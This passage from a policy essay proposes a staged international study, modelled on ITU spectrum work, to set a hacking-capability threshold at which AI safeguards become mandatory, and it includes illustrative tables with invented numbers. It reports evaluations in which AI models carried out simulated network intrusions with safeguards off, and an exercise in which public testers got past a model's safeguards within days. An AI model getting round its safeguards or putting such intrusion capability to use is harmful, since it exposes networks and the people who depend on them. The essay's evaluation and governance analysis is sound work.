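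The mandate should also leave the choice of test to the experts, because governments already know roughly where their companies' models stand. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the strongest American models had completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 would have met a threshold of one success in ten, but not one of five in ten.

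### Should a limit apply in the meantime?

The mandate would have to say whether any limit applies during the 44 weeks. If none does, a state that opposes limits gains from every delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends having limits in force while a new organisation works out when to relax them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, treats keeping that ability as a goal in itself. Waiting also leaves defenders exposed. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest hacking test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

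However, an interim limit gives the states that like it a reason to delay the study. The satellite limits of 2000 show how long a limit can stay in place when changing it requires consensus.

The best compromise is probably a standstill, in which developers would promise not to weaken the safeguards they already apply to hacking requests for 52 weeks. This would require no test or numerical threshold. However, it would place the heaviest obligations on developers who are already careful. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in the joint tests, so Moonshot would have to do almost nothing to comply.

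### Two groups and a deadlock rule (8 weeks)

Two groups would then work in parallel. A risk group of cybersecurity agencies, hospitals, power companies and insurers would propose a tolerable number of incidents and estimate the number of attackers. A test group from the government institutes would choose the tasks, settings and grading. Keeping the groups apart makes it harder for anyone to choose a tolerable risk based on which models would exceed the resulting threshold. Task Group 5/1 also received its inputs from separate expert groups.

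The participants will disagree, and the US agencies' dispute over 24 GHz shows what can happen without a rule for ending a deadlock. The ITU records both positions, which keeps everyone involved but can leave gaps in the baseline, as it did for apportionment. An arbiter would be quicker, but a government that lost on a crucial input might reject the whole study.

The study could combine the two approaches for test methods. If a dispute lasted more than ten working days, each side would submit one value, and three scientists from uninvolved countries would pick one of the two. Since the scientists could not choose a value in between, an extreme proposal would probably lose. The study would still have to include a sensitivity analysis using the losing value.

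No arbiter should choose the tolerable level of risk, because that is a political decision. If the risk group could not agree on one level, it would forward two, and every study would use both.

### Freezing the inputs (4 weeks)

Task Group 5/1 had a deadline for inputs but kept discussing them afterwards. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that at one meeting, members began a table to compare results while still debating network load and antenna gain.

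Something similar is happening in the current cycle. Nokia, Qualcomm and Ericsson's *Considerations of parameters, methodology and assumptions for sharing studies* (2026) reached Working Party 5D in January, more than six months after the extended deadline for inputs. A presentation by techUK, a British technology trade association, quotes draft text on going "beyond the baseline characteristics". Members had not agreed on the sentence, and the word "sensitivity" was in separate square brackets.

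An AI study would need a stricter rule, because anyone could work out whose model a late change would help. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, in which testers write and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. It also recommends that testers adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report scores on another that they have not looked at. But it does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards or trials with people, so the test group would have to write some of its own rules.

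On the day of the freeze, a template with invented values might look like this:

| Entry | Baseline value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Hosted models | Mandate |
| Tolerable risk | 0.05 extra severe incidents a year | Risk group |
| Attackers | 100 groups, each making two attempts a year | Risk group |
| Allowed uplift | 0.00025 per attempt | Calculated from the rows above |
| Tasks | 200 unseen tasks in simulated networks with active defenders | Test group |
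| Attempts | Five per task, with the average as the score | Test group |
| Token limit | 100 million per attempt, with scores also reported at 2.5 million and 50 million | Test group |
| Safeguards | Switched off | Test group |
| Grading | Automatic, with people checking one result in ten | Test group |
| Conversion to uplift | None below a score of 30%; each team estimates the increase above that | Test group |
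| Study details | Model version, dates, funding, and any departure from the baseline | Study authors |

The template asks for scores at three token limits because the limit strongly affects what models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let leading models reliably complete hacking tasks of about 14 hours, up from about 2. No model in those tests finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Five attempts should be enough, since Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five and then levelled off. The number of tasks also matters, because solving one more would raise a model's score by four points in a set of 25 but by only half a point in a set of 200.

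A frozen test can go out of date before the study ends. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not planted a way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". The test group should therefore write a reserve of harder tasks before the freeze, with a rule for when to use them, such as when any model scores above 90%.

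States would also have to decide whether to allow corrections to the baseline after it is frozen. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy, so a ban on corrections would sometimes preserve a faulty test. But if corrections are easy to make, a government can try to remove any inconvenient assumption by calling it a mistake.

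A dry run on older models would take most of the four weeks and should find many of the faults. After that, the three arbiters would approve a correction only where a test did not match the template, and every team would rerun the affected tasks.

### Studies on one template (12 weeks)

At least three teams from different countries, ideally including the United States and China, would fill in the same template. With only two studies, nobody could tell which was the outlier. The teams would spend eight weeks on the baseline and four on sensitivity analyses, and each would deposit its baseline results before seeing anyone else's.

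Eight weeks should be enough to run the tests. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, although they ran only some of their tests. Computing costs should also be manageable. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $50 an attempt, five attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $50,000 per model. Reading transcripts and checking for faults would probably take longer than the runs.

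AI companies have evidence that nobody else has, but they gain from a loose threshold. They could submit studies on the same template and give the institutes their full logs, with their results in separate columns that don't count towards the minimum of three. They should also meet the same deadline. ITU's document list shows that Huawei submitted a study on car radar only a week before Task Group 5/1's last meeting opened, which left other members little time to check it.

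**Confidentiality.** Only testers would see the tasks and transcripts, because these could help attackers. The teams would publish the template, all scores and every sensitivity analysis, so that outsiders could still look for errors.

Each team could run the same three sensitivity analyses and add one of its choice. If teams chose all their own analyses, they could pick the ones that help their side, but a fixed list alone may leave out an important assumption. An AI study could also put an overview table of inputs and results before each set of studies, as Cook's task group did.

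The results of the three common analyses might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and each is the test score at which safeguards would become mandatory:

| Inputs | Institute A | Institute B | University C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42% | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| *Sensitivity:* 300 attacking groups instead of 100 | 34% | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| *Sensitivity:* hosted models get half as much of the tolerable risk | 36% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
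| *Sensitivity:* attackers spend ten times as many tokens | 37% | 36% | 41% | 48% |

The three independent baselines are within six points of each other. With 200 tasks, chance alone could move a score in this range by about seven points either way, so the teams agree about as well as expected. The estimated number of attackers matters more than the choice of team. Tripling it lowers every threshold by 7 to 13 points, so negotiators should spend their time on that estimate.

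Developer D has the loosest result in every row. In the last row, D found that extra tokens moved the threshold by only two points, while the other teams found four or five. D may have tested a different model or used worse settings, and an institute could check by rerunning D's test.

### Options and a negotiation (4 weeks and 12 weeks)

The report would offer two or three treaty options, each linked to the results that support it. With the invented numbers, they could be:

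- Safeguards become mandatory at 40%, the strictest independent baseline.
- They become mandatory at 46%, the loosest independent baseline.
- They become mandatory at 33% at first, and at 42% after a year if incidents stay within the forecast.

A cap on the number of options forces states to merge similar ones. The ITU has no such cap, and CEPT counted six options for one band in 2023. But a government whose option disappears may call the report rigged. A fair rule would be to include an option if at least one study supports it under assumptions stated in the report. Unlike the ITU's reports, the AI report should also show the expected number of incidents if states agree on nothing.

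The main choice in the negotiation is whether to wait for every state to accept the limit or let a smaller group go first. Waiting would give the limit more authority but let any one government block it. The limit could instead take effect for the states that had accepted it once they included both the United States and China. That would give each of the two a veto, but a limit that either ignored would achieve little anyway.

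### Signs of failure

Three problems would suggest that the study was no longer helping states agree:

- **States reopen the baseline after seeing results.** One request may be a real correction. Several requests that would all move the threshold in the same direction are a bad sign. The remedy is to run them as sensitivity analyses and leave the baseline alone.
- **Results match their sponsors' interests.** One loose result from a developer proves little. But if there were three company studies and three independent ones, the chance that the companies would have the three loosest results by luck is one in twenty. National institutes need the same check, because a government may want a threshold just above its own companies' models.
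- **States use the study to delay.** They may name their experts late, ask for another round of tests, or insist that no talks begin until the science is complete. Fixed dates would help, with a rule that the report goes ahead with whatever studies are ready.

If fewer than three independent teams finish, the report should say so and offer no thresholds. Without this rule, a government could withdraw its team and leave a rival's result as the only one.

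### Tightening, loosening and ending the limit

Finke looked at major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that states what would show its purpose had been achieved. Most only explain how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke then rated several possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, including these four:

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
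|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

No condition does well on everything, which is a good reason to combine them. Finke's proposal, designed for a limit on training computation, gives states five years to agree on the conditions for relaxing that limit. They could then extend the agreement by two years or end it.

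Five years is too long to wait before reviewing a hacking threshold, since task length would double almost 13 times at AISI's estimated rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between two rival countries. As computing power grows, each country has less time to respond if the other cheats. In the paper's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, and a release limit requires states to give up less than a pause does. Still, they suggest holding the first review well before 18 months. Twelve months after the limit takes effect would be a sensible date.

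The review would be a shorter version of the original study. States would tighten the limit if there were more minor break-ins than forecast, or if new trials showed that models with a given score helped attackers more than expected. They could loosen it if better defences made models with the same score less dangerous. A year without incidents should not be enough to loosen it, because the limit itself may have prevented them. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep a limit could stage incidents.

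Stronger safeguards could justify allowing more capable models, but they would need rigorous testing. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A review should therefore rely on an open challenge lasting weeks.

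By then, testers would probably also need harder tasks. They should run the old and new tasks on the same models to find out which new score corresponds to 40% on the old test. Otherwise they could loosen or tighten the limit by accident.

States also have to decide what happens if they cannot agree at the review. Whether the old limit continues or lapses by default, the side that prefers that outcome can get it by refusing to talk. One solution is to recalculate the limit with the new inputs and apply the result unless states agree on something else. The whole agreement would end after three years unless they renewed it. Finke points out that a fixed end date gives developers time to prepare and lobbyists a deadline to target, but a state may be more willing to try a new kind of limit if it knows when it can leave.

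Finke suggests four months' notice for earlier withdrawal, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time. Under a limit on release, the time hospitals and software makers would need to prepare for models without safeguards is more relevant. Nobody has a good estimate of this time, so states could start with four months and have the risk group revise it at the first review.
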